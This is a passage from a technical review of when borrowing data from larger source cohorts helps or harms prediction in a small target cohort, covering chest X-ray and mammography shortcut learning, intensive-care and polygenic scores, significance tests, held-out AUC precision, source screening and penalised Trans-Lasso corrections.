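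It is hard to tell how much of this difference is medical and how much comes from data collection. Trained staff filled in the US registry, whereas software extracted the Paris data from hospital records. The software could not find the type of procedure for 12% of patients, and the researchers recorded missing values as normal. Random errors in a predictor pull its coefficient toward zero, which could explain part of the weaker effect of procedure risk. The local refit adapts to those errors, which helps if the hospital uses the same software to calculate future scores.

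### When a model recognises the hospital

Differences in baseline risk cause more trouble when a pooled model can detect which cohort a person belongs to. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *When More is Less*, using four chest X-ray datasets from different hospitals, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, they trained a neural network on one dataset and then on that dataset plus a second one, which gave 108 settings. They divided the test images into four groups, the diseased and the healthy from each of the two hospitals, and recorded the accuracy for the group where it was lowest.

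Adding the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 settings (43%), even though half of the groups came from that hospital. When Compton and colleagues kept the number of training images fixed, so that adding the hospital made the data more varied but not larger, the share rose to 51%.

Compton and colleagues' explanation starts with disease rates. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of images in one dataset and 1.3% in another, so in the combined data an image's origin predicts its label. Origin is also very easy to detect. A network given only the central 8 by 8 pixels of an image could separate two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy. A network that relies on origin does better on diseased patients where the disease is common and on healthy patients where it is rare, but worse on everyone else. This pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 harmful settings. For most diseases,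 the damage was greater when the added hospital had a lower rate of the disease than the original one.

One remedy is to discard healthy images from one hospital until both have the same disease rate. This beat plain pooling in 45 of the 47 settings where pooling had hurt, but it beat training on a single hospital in only 33 of them. In the 61 settings where pooling had helped, balancing made results worse in 26, probably because it discarded data.

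The 43% figure is not a rate of negative transfer. The worst group can belong to either hospital, so the study does not compare pooling with a target-only model in the target's own patients. Worst-group accuracy could also fall in a network that used origin only to set the correct baseline risk for each hospital, even though the network would rank patients within a hospital as well as before and its predicted risks would be right. It would predict disease less often where disease is rare, and so miss more of the patients who have it there. An earlier study of one pair of hospitals, cited by Compton and colleagues, found that training on both raised average accuracy and AUC on a test set drawn from both.

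A misleading feature harms ranking within a cohort when it varies from patient to patient. *SpurBreast* (2025) built training sets of breast MRI scans in which the scanner's magnetic field strength was correlated with the label. Networks reached nearly perfect accuracy in training and validation, but only about 50% on the test scans. Validation accuracy was high presumably because the validation scans contained the same false link. Links between the label and ethnicity, menopause or type of surgery did less harm, and test accuracy stayed above 70%.

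A later mammogram study does have a target-only comparison. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, used 5,997 exams from a Canadian screening programme, only 149 of them suspicious. They added abnormal cases from two outside collections to the training data and kept the Canadian test set fixed.

| Training data | AUC on Canadian test set |
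|---|---|
| Canadian exams only | 0.737 |
| Plus abnormal cases from a Chinese database | 0.644 |
| Plus abnormal cases from scanned films | 0.640 |
| Plus both | 0.620 |

Every outside image was abnormal, so during training any image that looked foreign was labelled positive. A classifier using the same image features identified the source dataset almost perfectly, even though all images had been processed identically. This proves that the model could have used the source as a shortcut to the label, but not that the shortcut caused the whole drop in performance. Each training batch had a fixed number of abnormal images, so the outside cases must have displaced most of the local abnormal images. The outside cases were also mostly obvious lesions, while findings in a screening programme tend to be subtle. The size of the drop is uncertain because the test set contained only about 30 suspicious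 exams, though performance fell with all three additions.

### Adding intensive-care data from other hospitals

Adding complete patient records from similar hospitals is a milder change, and the results are more mixed. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) used 12 hospitals from eICU, a US intensive-care database, with 1,500 training and 400 test patients from each. The study compared models trained to predict death on each expanded dataset with models trained only on the target hospital's data, so its metric measures negative transfer.

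With logistic regression, adding one particular hospital raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third. Shen and colleagues then tried to choose the additions by similarity. They trained a classifier to tell another hospital's patients from the target's, using predictors and outcomes, and treated hospitals as close when the classifier struggled. For hospital 199 the results were:

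| Training data | AUC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 only | 0.842 |
| Plus the three closest hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture from all the others | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most distant hospitals | 0.826 |

These differences are small. At the death rates typical of these hospitals, 5 to 10%, 400 test patients include 20 to 40 deaths, so a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 at one hospital could easily be chance. Across all pairs of hospitals, the distance correlated at −0.30 with the change in AUC when a model trained at one hospital was tested at another, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not correlate significantly with that change. Model type also mattered, and with one neural network, data from even the three most distant hospitals slightly improved predictions at hospital 443.

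In a later and larger study, *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) combined nine intensive-care databases covering 400,000 patients. For each target database, they estimated how many local patients a model trained only on local data needed to match models trained on outside data. For five of the six main databases, the answer was between about 1,500 and 15,000.

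A Chinese children's hospital needed only about 100 patients of its own for a local model to predict lactate or creatinine, two blood measurements, as well as direct transfer did. Similar units with more patients would do better with their own model. The outside data came almost entirely from adults. Children's creatinine was typically between half and two thirds of the level in the other databases, and the children's hospital had recorded some variables, such as mean blood pressure, only sparsely.

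Bohlen and colleagues tested pooling instead, by adding 55,832 Boston records to Dresden samples of increasing size. For predicting death, using the Dresden data alone became better at about 500 patients for logistic regression, 1,250 for an additive model with curved effects and 4,250 for boosted trees. At Dresden's death rate of 5.7%, those samples contain roughly 29, 71 and 242 deaths. The order fits the theory, because a more flexible model has more variance for outside data to reduce. But each of these thresholds compares the same type of model with and without the Boston data. A hospital with 2,000 patients may improve its boosted trees by adding Boston data and still do better with a simple local model, which Bohlen and colleagues recommend for samples of up to about that size.

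*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for 12 prediction tasks in three health systems. Pooling gave only modest improvements over using each system's complete data and was most useful when local data were limited. More sources are not necessarily better for a hospital with no labelled data either. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) tested networks on eye images from a dataset left out of training. Networks trained on two other datasets had an AUC 0.048 lower than those trained on the better one alone. The comparison did not include a target-only model, and nobody could have identified the better dataset without target labels.

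### Genetic risk scores

Polygenic risk scores have the same problems, but across thousands of small coefficients. Each score is the sum of a person's copies of many genetic variants, weighted by each variant's estimated effect. The estimates come from genome-wide association studies, in which most participants have European ancestry.

Polygenic scores built from European cohorts lose much of their accuracy in people of other ancestries. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* measured accuracy as the share of variation the scores explained in five traits. Relative to people of European ancestry, the scores kept on average 36.0% of their accuracy in the group the study labels American ancestry, 22.5% in people of East Asian ancestry and 3.8% in people of African ancestry. *Polygenic risk scores in neurological disorders* cites losses of 1.6-fold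 to 4.5-fold for other traits. Accuracy also varies within broad groups. *Explicitly modeling genetic ancestry to improve polygenic prediction accuracy for height* summarises research on US Latinos, which found that accuracy depends on how close people's ancestry is to that of the group used to build the score.

Part of the loss comes from differences between populations in how neighbouring variants are correlated. A measured variant in the score often has no effect of its own but tends to be inherited with one that does. With both variants standardised, the measured variant's coefficient is ρβ, where β is the causal variant's effect and ρ is the correlation between the two. If ρ is 0.9 in Europeans and 0.3 in another population, the European coefficient is three times too large in that population, even though the causal effect is the same in both.

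Allele frequencies also differ between cohorts. A variant with frequency p and effect size β contributes 2p(1 − p)β² to the variance of a trait. At a frequency of 40% that is 0.48β², and at 5% it is 0.095β², about a fifth as much. A rare variant adds less to the accuracy of any score, including one built locally, so this part of the loss is a matter of case mix. But a European study also estimates badly or misses variants that are rare in Europeans and common elsewhere. The effects themselves may also differ, as they appear to for APOE.

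None of these percentages compares a European-built score with one built on the small group alone. A standard approximation from quantitative genetics gives an idea of how that comparison would turn out. If variants together account for a share h² of the variation in a trait, and the genome behaves like M independent segments, a score estimated from n people explains about

$$R^2=\frac{h^2}{1+M/(n\,h^2)}$$

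If h² = 0.1 and M = 60,000, a score from a European study of a million people would explain 6.3% of the variation in Europeans. If the score kept 22.5% of that accuracy in another population, a study of that population would need about 98,000 people to match it. If it kept only 3.8%, the study would still need about 15,000. Populations of African ancestry have weaker correlations between neighbouring variants, and so more independent segments, which means the number needed there is probably higher. Under these assumptions, a European-built score usually beats a target-only score for a group of a few thousand people. The better score may still have very little practical value, since the substance-use scores explained at most 0.47% of the variation in people of African ancestry.

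Many associations found in Europeans have been replicated in other groups, as *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction* notes, although how far European findings carry over remains uncertain. This suggests borrowing the information about *which* variants matter without borrowing the sizes of their effects. PRS-CSx, a method for combining studies of several ancestries, does this with a shared shrinkage prior. A prior is an assumption about how large the effects are likely to be before anyone sees the data. After rescaling for each study's size and noise, the effect of variant j in population k has the prior

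$$\beta_{jk}\sim N(0,\ \varphi\,\psi_j)$$

where φ sets the overall strength of shrinkage and ψⱼ belongs to the variant and is the same in every population. A strong signal in the European study raises ψⱼ, so the method shrinks the small group's estimate for that variant less. With no signal in any study, ψⱼ is close to zero and the estimates nearly vanish. The prior is centred on zero, not on the European effect, so the small group's effect can have a different size or even the opposite sign.

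PRS-CSx accounts for each population's correlations between neighbouring variants and produces a separate score for each one. The analyst then uses a further sample from the target group to find the best weighted sum of these scores. If the European score predicts poorly in that sample, its weight can fall toward zero, but the estimated weight will be imprecise if the sample is small.

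## How can harm be detected when the target cohort is small?

Harm from borrowing is hard to detect in a small target cohort because any check relies on the same scarce data that motivated the borrowing. A significance test for a difference between the cohorts often misses differences large enough to do harm. Comparing the borrowing model with a target-only model on the same held-out people is more direct, but detecting a small gain or loss this way usually requires hundreds of events.

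### Why a significance test is a poor guide

The model with no predictors again has 100 target people, 10,000 source people and a standard deviation of 1. The observed difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(1/100 + 1/10,000), or 0.1005, and pooling does harm when the true difference d is larger than this standard error. A 5% test detects a difference when the observed one is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is one standard error, the test detects it only 17% of the time. At d = 0.2, where pooling multiplies the error by 3.9, the test detects the difference 51% of the time.

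One rule is to pool the two cohorts unless the test detects a difference between them. The table shows the error of this test-then-pool rule and of always pooling, both relative to the error from using the target cohort alone.

| True difference d | Chance that the test detects it | Pooling | Test-then-pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 8% | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 0.99 | 1.25 |
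| 0.2 | 51% | 3.93 | 2.42 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 8.83 | 1.96 |
| 0.4 | 98% | 15.69 | 1.22 |

At d = 0.1, pooling and the target-only average are about equally good, but using the test to choose between them gives an error 25% higher than always using the target-only average. The test tends to find a difference in samples where the target average happens to be far from the true value, so the rule tends to keep the target average when it is least accurate.

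A more cautious rule pools only if the observed difference is below one standard error. It never raises the error by more than about 26%. But when the cohorts are identical, it lowers the error by only 20%, while plain pooling would lower it by 99%. Any cutoff involves this trade-off. In a cohort of this size, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that pooling is safe.

### How precise is a held-out score?

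The direct check is to score the borrowing model and the target-only model on target people whose data went into neither. Suppose m of these people have the event, k do not, and the C-statistic (AUC) is A. A standard approximation for its standard error is

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(m-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(k-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{mk}$$

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUC of 0.75 with 50 events and 500 non-events, the standard error is 0.041, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 0.83. More non-events would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only bring the standard error down to 0.040. Many reported gains are smaller than this, such as the 0.013 that Shen and colleagues found at hospital 199.

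Scoring both models on the same people makes the comparison more precise. If the test sample happens to contain people who are hard to rank, both scores fall and the difference between them changes less. When the two scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of r across repeated test samples, the standard error of their difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}}=\text{SE}\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

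If the two models were tested on separate samples (r = 0), the standard error of the difference between them would be 0.058. Testing both on the same people, with a correlation of r = 0.9, reduces it to 0.018. An observed gain would still have to be about 0.036 to be significant at the 5% level, and an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.02 would need about 330 events. Using the same people helps less when the two models rank them very differently, because r is then lower.

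Analysts can estimate this standard error with a bootstrap. They draw people from the test set with replacement, compute both C-statistics on the same draw, record the difference, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The standard deviation of the differences is the estimate. For a score that averages a loss over people, such as squared error, analysts can instead subtract the two losses for each person and divide the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of people.

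Both methods treat the fitted models as fixed, but a different target cohort would have produced different models. The transfer gain is an average over such cohorts, so its true uncertainty is larger than either method estimates.

### Nested cross-validation

Few small cohorts can spare a separate test set. Nested cross-validation lets everyone serve in turn as a test case while keeping the choice of penalties separate from the scoring:

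1. Split the target cohort into, say, five parts with similar numbers of events, and set one part aside.
2. On the other four parts, choose the ridge and lasso penalties by an inner round of cross-validation and fit the target-only model.
3. On the same four parts plus the source data, carry out the whole borrowing method, including any choice of predictors, source cohorts and penalties.
4. Use both models to predict the outcomes of the people set aside, and record the two losses for each person.
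5. Repeat for the other four parts and average the paired differences. Then repeat everything with new random splits.

If an analyst chose each method's settings on the same people used to score it, the comparison would favour the method with more settings, which is usually the one that borrows from the source cohort.

Even when done properly, nested cross-validation is biased toward borrowing, because each target-only model learns from only 80% of the cohort. In the one-average example, pooling appears to help up to d = 0.112 when compared with a model trained on 80 target people, but it does harm from d = 0.1005 when all 100 are used. Using ten parts instead of five reduces this bias. The training sets also overlap, so the five results are not independent and the usual standard error is too small. Repeating the random splits and averaging the results reduces the variation due to how the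 cohort is divided, but not the uncertainty due to having only, say, 50 events.

### Screening several sources

An analyst with several source cohorts can use cross-validation to decide which ones to borrow from. Tian and Feng (2021) propose a method for this in *Transfer Learning under High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* and provide it in the R package glmtrans. The method randomly divides the target data into three parts. For each pair of parts, it fits one lasso to those target data alone and another to the same data pooled with one source, then scores both on the third part. The score is the average negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model gave low probability to the observed outcomes.

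Let L₀ be the average loss of the target-only lasso over the three parts, σ̂ the standard deviation of its three losses, and Lₖ the average loss with source k added. The screen keeps source k if

$$L_k-L_0\le C_0\max(\hat\sigma,\,0.01)$$

where C₀ is a positive constant. The method then pools all the sources that pass with the target data and uses the target data alone to correct the result.

The screen tolerates some harm. Suppose the three target-only losses are 0.30, 0.36 and 0.42, so L₀ is 0.36 and σ̂ is 0.06. With C₀ = 1, a source that raises the loss to 0.41 still passes. This makes sense if the later correction removes much of the bias, but passing is not evidence that plain pooling would help. The tolerance is also very uncertain, because a standard deviation computed from three independent normal values can easily be a fifth of the true value or nearly twice it.

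Tian and Feng prove that in large samples, with a suitable C₀, the screen is very likely to pick exactly the sources whose contrast is below some limit. They assume that every other source differs clearly from the target, so the result does not cover sources near the break-even point.

Their simulations used 200 target observations, ten sources of 200 observations each, and 2,000 predictors, of which 20 mattered in the target. The unhelpful sources had large coefficients on a different set of predictors. The screened method performed almost as well as a method given the list of good sources. When few sources were good, using all ten did worse than the target-only lasso, even with the correction.

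Tian and Feng also predicted which party won each county in the 2020 US presidential election. Each of eight states served in turn as the target, with the other 48 states in the dataset as sources. These are the error rates in four of the eight, averaged over 500 random splits:

| Target state | Target-only lasso | Pooled lasso | Corrected, all sources | Corrected, screened sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
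| Georgia | 7.0% | 10.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Illinois | 5.7% | 7.9% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Mississippi | 7.5% | 22.0% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Virginia | 9.5% | 21.4% | 7.2% | 7.2% |

Pooling did harm in these four states and helped in the other four. The correction alone removed almost all of the harm, and screening lowered the error by at most 0.4 percentage points in any of the eight states. The choice of comparator also matters, because in Mississippi, boosted trees fitted to the state's own counties had an error of 5.3%, lower than any method in the table.

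The threshold can fail badly when the model has the wrong form. Tian (2026), in *Multi-Source Transfer Learning of Sparse Single-Index Models*, simulated outcomes that followed an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, with two good and two bad sources. The screen's accuracy was 38% when all cohorts had the same curve, and 40% and 2% when the source curves were shifted slightly or further to the side. (These figures are probably the share of runs in which all four sources were classified correctly, since random guessing would get half of the individual sources right.)

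Keeping the two sources with the lowest loss, instead of applying a threshold, raised the accuracy to 100%, 100% and 26%. The losses were therefore informative in the first two cases, but thresholding lost that information. However, choosing sources by rank requires knowing how many are good, and it does not help a clinic with only one source cohort.

Kim, Glymour and colleagues (2025), in *Improving accuracy in the estimation of probable dementia*, used glmtrans on a real small cohort. The source was 6,630 participants in a US survey of older people, whose dementia status came from an algorithm. The target was 2,388 people with a detailed cognitive assessment. The check gave no sign of negative transfer, but among people who answered the survey themselves, the target included only 23 Black and 18 Hispanic participants with dementia. Splitting each group three ways would leave about eight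 and six cases per part, too few for passing the check to be reassuring.

### Estimating the transfer gain

Cherkaoui and colleagues estimate the gain from pooling the two cohorts. They fit ridge regressions to the target and source data, insert the estimated coefficients into the formulas for the expected errors of the target-only and pooled models, and take the difference between the two errors. They also correct for random error in the coefficients, which would otherwise make the cohorts look more different than they are.

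The one-average case shows how this works. Let D be the observed difference between the two averages and SE its standard error. The true gain from pooling is (N/(n + N))² × (SE² − d²). On average D² exceeds d² by SE², so D² − SE² is an unbiased estimate of d², and the estimated gain is

$$\widehat{\text{gain}}=\left(\frac{N}{n+N}\right)^2\left(2\,\text{SE}^2-D^2\right)$$

The estimated benefit of pooling is positive when the observed difference between the cohorts is less than 1.41 standard errors. An analyst who pools whenever the estimate is positive will pool about 65% of the time at the break-even point, where pooling neither helps nor harms. With 100 people in the target cohort, 10,000 in the source cohort and a true difference of d = 0.2, the analyst will still pool 28% of the time.

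Cherkaoui and colleagues also derive a test that limits the chance of approving a harmful transfer to a chosen level δ. It approves the transfer only if the estimated gain, after a correction for bias, is more than √((1 − δ)/δ) times its standard deviation, which is 4.4 times for δ = 5%. In the one-average case, this test can never approve pooling, even if the two observed averages are identical. Apart from the common factor (N/(n + N))², the estimated gain is at most 2 SE², while 4.4 standard deviations come to at least 6.2 SE². But evidence accumulates over coefficients, so with 50 uncorrelated coefficients and a known standard deviation, the test would approve identical cohorts about three times in four.

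Because the formal test can be too cautious, Cherkaoui and colleagues use a looser rule. They subtract α standard deviations from the estimated gain and accept the source data if the result is positive. In all their experiments they set α to 0.01, which subtracts only a hundredth of a standard deviation, so the rule accepts almost any positive estimate. This α is not a 1% significance level. The algorithm applies the rule to the source data chunk by chunk, and its greedy version takes the most promising chunk from any source at each step.

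The rule typically uses about 50 target observations for validation. Cherkaoui and colleagues consider this a modest requirement, but in a cohort of 100 it halves the data left for fitting and roughly doubles the variance of a simple target-only estimate. For regression, the gain formula uses only the validation group's predictors, so that group could in principle consist of people whose outcomes are still unknown. However, the experiments also used the validation group to choose the ridge penalty, which requires outcomes.

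In simulations with 50 coefficients and target cohorts of 100 or more, the rule did about as well as pooling when the cohorts were similar and the target sample was small. When the cohorts were very different, it matched the target-only model. These results are averages over 250 runs, so the rule could still have made wrong decisions on single datasets. In further simulations, the rule stopped borrowing as the contrast or the source noise grew, but these used 10,000 target observations and are less relevant to small cohorts. On two real datasets, most of the methods compared, including this one, stayed close to the target-only model. Cherkaoui and colleagues conclude that the main benefit on these datasets was preventing large losses.

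The earlier test by Obst and colleagues applies to fine-tuning, which starts from the source coefficients and adjusts them in small steps to fit the target data. The test checks whether the fine-tuned model has a lower expected squared error than the target-only model for a new person with given predictor values. Its results can therefore support transfer for some members of a cohort and not for others. In simulations by Cherkaoui and colleagues, Obst and colleagues' method barely improved on the target-only model.

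### Adding source data in portions

An analyst can also add the source data in portions, as Yang and colleagues did, and stop when the error on held-out target people starts to rise. In a small cohort, noise can hide this turning point. In the earlier example with 300 target observations, 100 coefficients and μ = 0.3, adding the best number of source observations lowers the excess error from 0.125 to 0.102. If another 100 people are held out for testing, the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.03 even in a paired comparison, so the analyst would often fail to detect the improvement of 0.023. The lowest of several noisy error estimates is also likely to be low partly by luck, so the analyst needs to measure the final model's error on people who weren't used to choose the stopping point.

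### Comparing coefficients

Fitting the same regression in each cohort and comparing the coefficients can show where the cohorts differ. If a coefficient has opposite signs in the two cohorts, as inspired oxygen does in Dresden and Boston, an analyst may trace the reversal to a difference in coding, which could not be identified from any overall score.

Separate tests of each coefficient have the same low power as the test of one average. A joint test has more power when many coefficients differ. It divides each difference by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up (with an adjustment if the estimates are correlated). Suppose the source cohort is very large and every coefficient differs by exactly one standard error, the point at which pooling neither helps nor harms. A 5% joint test then detects the difference about 54% of the time with 10 coefficients and 78% with 20, compared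 with 17% for one. The joint test is less useful when only one or two coefficients differ, because the others add noise.

The joint test requires unpenalised estimates with reliable standard errors, and a cohort with few events may not provide them. Penalised coefficients are a poor substitute because a strong penalty in the target cohort can make its coefficients look smaller than the source coefficients even if the true values are equal.

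Published lists of differences can also mislead if they include only significant results, because in a small group only a large estimated difference can be significant. Kim and colleagues reported only coefficient differences that were significant and appeared in at least half of 1,000 resampled fits. These were largest for Black participants, followed by Hispanic and then White participants. Selecting for significance may explain part of the contrast with the White group. It cannot explain why the differences were larger for Black than for Hispanic participants, because the Hispanic group was smaller.

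Coefficient comparisons may be more reliable than predictive losses when the shape of the relation varies between cohorts. Tian scaled each set of coefficients to the same length, then ranked sources by their largest coefficient difference from the target. This ranking was 93%, 88% and 80% accurate in the three simulated cases, but it was much more accurate than ranking by loss in only the third case. The method also requires knowing how many sources are good.

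### Checking calibration as well as ranking

A borrowed model can rank people well and still give them the wrong risks. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, and the simplest check compares the number of events the model predicts with the number that occurred. Even a small cohort can reveal a large error in baseline risk this way. Suppose a model gives each of 550 people a risk of 10%, so it predicts 55 events, with a standard deviation of about 7. If everybody's true odds are half what the model predicts, about 29 events will occur on average, which is nearly four standard deviations below the prediction.

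The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are too spread out. The analyst converts each predicted risk to log odds and fits a logistic regression of the observed outcome with that as the only predictor. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. Consider the simulation by Nieboer and colleagues where the coefficient was 3 in the source and 2 in the target. The slope would be 0.67, although borrowing left the C-statistic unchanged. The slope is harder to estimate than the number of events. With 50 events, 500 non-events and an AUC of 0.75, its standard error is about 0.16.

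A poor slope in the borrowed model does not prove negative transfer, because the target-only model may be worse. Kim and colleagues compared a published dementia model with a refit of the same model to their own target data. These are the results for people who answered the survey themselves:

| Group | Dementia cases | Published model: AUC | Published model: slope | Local refit: AUC | Local refit: slope |
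|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Hispanic | 18 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| White | 155 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The AUCs are almost identical within each group, but the slopes differ widely. The local refit was much worse calibrated than the published model in the two small groups, as expected from overfitting, and better calibrated in the White group. The comparison favours the refits because Kim and colleagues fitted them to bootstrap samples and tested them on the full target data, so about 63% of the people in each test had also been used for fitting. The refits would probably be even worse calibrated in new Black and Hispanic participants, and their advantage in the White group may be smaller than it looks.

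## How does a penalised correction to the source model work?

A penalised correction keeps the coefficients of the source model except where the target data give clear evidence of a difference. If the cohorts differ in only a few coefficients, estimating the correction takes far fewer target observations than fitting a whole model. The correction can miss most of the difference when many coefficients differ slightly, and the result can then be worse than a target-only model.

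### The two steps

Bastani (2018), in *Predicting with Proxies*, gave the basic version for a single source. The analyst first fits an ordinary regression to the source cohort:

$$\hat\beta_S=\arg\min_\beta\ \frac1N\lVert y_S-X_S\beta\rVert_2^2$$

Here y holds the outcomes, X the predictors, and the double bars with a 2 stand for a sum of squares. The analyst then uses the target data to estimate the contrast δ under a lasso penalty:

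$$\hat\delta=\arg\min_\delta\ \frac1n\lVert y_T-X_T(\hat\beta_S+\delta)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_1$$

where ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. The corrected model has the coefficients β̂_S + δ̂. With a very large λ there is no correction, and the result is direct transfer. With λ = 0 the result is an unpenalised target-only regression. The second step uses the source coefficients but no source records, which helps when hospitals cannot share patient data.

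Li, Cai and Li (2020), in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression*, extended the method to several sources and to data with more coefficients than people. Their version, Trans-Lasso, starts with a lasso on the source and target data together:

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\ \frac{1}{2(n+N)}\sum_{\text{cohorts}}\lVert y-Xw\rVert_2^2+\lambda_w\lVert w\rVert_1$$

$$\hat\delta=\arg\min_\delta\ \frac{1}{2n}\lVert y_T-X_T(\hat w+\delta)\rVert_2^2+\lambda_\delta\lVert\delta\rVert_1$$

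The final coefficients are ŵ + δ̂. With one source and the same predictor distribution in both cohorts, ŵ includes a fraction N/(n + N) of the contrast, as a pooled average does, and the second step has to remove it.

Under covariate shift, pooling the cohorts in the first step can spread a difference in one coefficient to others. Suppose the cohorts are the same size and only the first of two coefficients differs, by 0.3. If the predictors are uncorrelated in both cohorts, the pooled coefficients differ from the target's by 0.15 and 0. If the predictors have a correlation of 0.8 in the source only, they differ by 0.12 and 0.07. Bastani's first step avoids this problem because it uses the source data alone.

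### An example with five coefficients

When the predictors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the second step treats each coefficient separately. Let D be the target-only estimate minus the source coefficient. The Trans-Lasso objective then amounts to minimising ½(D − δ)² + λ|δ|, which gives a simple rule. If D lies between −λ and λ, the correction is zero. Otherwise the correction is D, moved toward zero by λ. (Bastani's objective has no factor of ½, so its threshold is λ/2.)

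The following example uses a threshold of 0.15. Only the third coefficient really differs between the cohorts.

| Source | Target-only estimate | Difference D | Correction | Corrected | Truth in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.34 | −0.19 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

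The squared errors of the five coefficients add up to 0.090 for direct transfer, 0.037 for the target-only estimate and 0.012 for the corrected model. The correction discards the four differences that are only noise and keeps the real one, but shrinks it from −0.34 to −0.19. The true difference is −0.30, and this excess shrinkage accounts for all of the corrected model's remaining error.

Penalising the target-only model would not close the gap. Even with the best penalty for this sample, its error is 0.025 with ridge and 0.027 with the lasso.

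Now suppose the target coefficients are all 0.14 higher than the source's. If the target data estimated every difference exactly, all five would fall below the threshold of 0.15 and the correction would leave the source coefficients unchanged. The error would be 5 × 0.14² = 0.098, slightly more than direct transfer gave in the first case. With the same random errors as in the table, two of the observed differences exceed the threshold, and the correction reduces the error to 0.063. This is still negative transfer, because the target-only estimate has an error of 0.037.

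### Why penalise the difference?

In the first example, a target-only lasso with a threshold of 0.15 would shrink the second coefficient from 0.21 to 0.06, although its true value is 0.30, and the total error would be 0.069. Shrinking coefficients toward zero makes sense when most predictors have no effect, but clinical predictors are usually in the model because they have one. The penalised correction instead assumes that most effects are nearly the same in both cohorts.

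Bastani supports this assumption with two datasets. One comes from the travel site Expedia, where hotel clicks are plentiful and bookings are rare. Models of the two outcomes had nearly the same coefficients except for price, which discouraged bookings much more than clicks. The source here is a different outcome rather than a different group of people, but the method is the same. In random subsamples of 10,000 page views, the corrected model closed half the performance gap between the best simpler method and a model fitted to more than two million views.

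The other dataset is closer to the problem of a small cohort. The target was 301 patients of a medium-sized healthcare provider, the source was 980 patients of two larger ones, and the outcome was a diabetes diagnosis. The correction often changed the coefficients of two diagnosis codes. The code for impaired fasting glucose appeared in the records of 4.6% of source patients and 0.6% of target patients, possibly because doctors at the target provider did not want to ask patients to fast. The code for obesity appeared for 5.6% of source patients and 0.9% of target patients, even though recorded body mass index did not differ significantly between the two groups.

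The corrected model had the highest average AUC over 100 random splits. But 0.6% of 301 is about two patients, so the target data provide very little evidence about the right coefficient for that code. In Bastani's simulations, the target-only comparator had no penalty. If the target-only model here also had none, it was a weak comparator, because it was fitted with about 100 predictors and only 39 diabetics.

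Simpler ways of combining the cohorts cannot exploit a contrast concentrated in a few coefficients. In the one-average example, even the best weighting has at least half the error of the better single estimate. Bastani proves a similar limit for regression, where averaging the two models or pooling the data with extra weight on the target improves on the better single model by at most a constant factor.

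The correction can reach a given sum of absolute errors with a much smaller target cohort than the simpler methods need. If the model has p coefficients and k of them differ between source and target, the required cohort size grows with p² for the simpler methods and with k² times a squared logarithm for the correction. With 100 coefficients of which five differ, p² is 10,000 and k² is 25, though the logarithms and constants reduce this advantage.

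The result also requires a large source cohort. Random error in the source model is spread thinly over all the coefficients. A lasso cannot find differences of this kind, so most of the error remains in the corrected model.

### How small must the contrast be?

Li and colleagues derive the squared error of Trans-Lasso when the analyst knows which sources are close to the target. Let s be the number of target coefficients that are not zero, and let h be a limit on the total contrast, meaning the sum of its absolute values. Up to a constant factor, the error is at most

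$$\frac{s\log p}{n+N}+\min\left\{\frac{s\log p}{n},\ h\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}},\ h^2\right\}$$

The first term is the error a lasso would have if all n + N people came from the target population. The rest is the error due to the contrast, and it is the smallest of three quantities.

The last term, h², is the most error the contrast can add without a correction, and the middle term is the error after the correction. With p predictors of variance 1 and a noise standard deviation of 1, the largest of the p random errors in the target estimates is about √(2 log p/n), so a threshold λ of roughly this size keeps out nearly all the noise. A true difference below λ stays in the model and adds its square to the error. For a larger difference, shrinkage leaves an error of about λ, which adds about λ². Either way, the added error is at most about λ times the absolute difference, so the total over all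 coefficients is at most about λh.

The remaining quantity, s log p/n, is the error of a target-only lasso. Borrowing therefore improves the rate only if both other terms are much smaller than this. The first term requires N to be much larger than n. For the contrast, setting h√(log p/n) well below s log p/n and dividing both sides by √(log p/n) gives

$$h\ll s\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}}$$

The total contrast has to be well below s times the smallest difference that the target data can distinguish from noise. This condition follows from the formula in the Trans-Lasso preprint, although the preprint's text gives a looser one. *Residual Importance Weighted Transfer Learning For High-dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhao, Zheng and Leng, 2023) also states the stricter condition.

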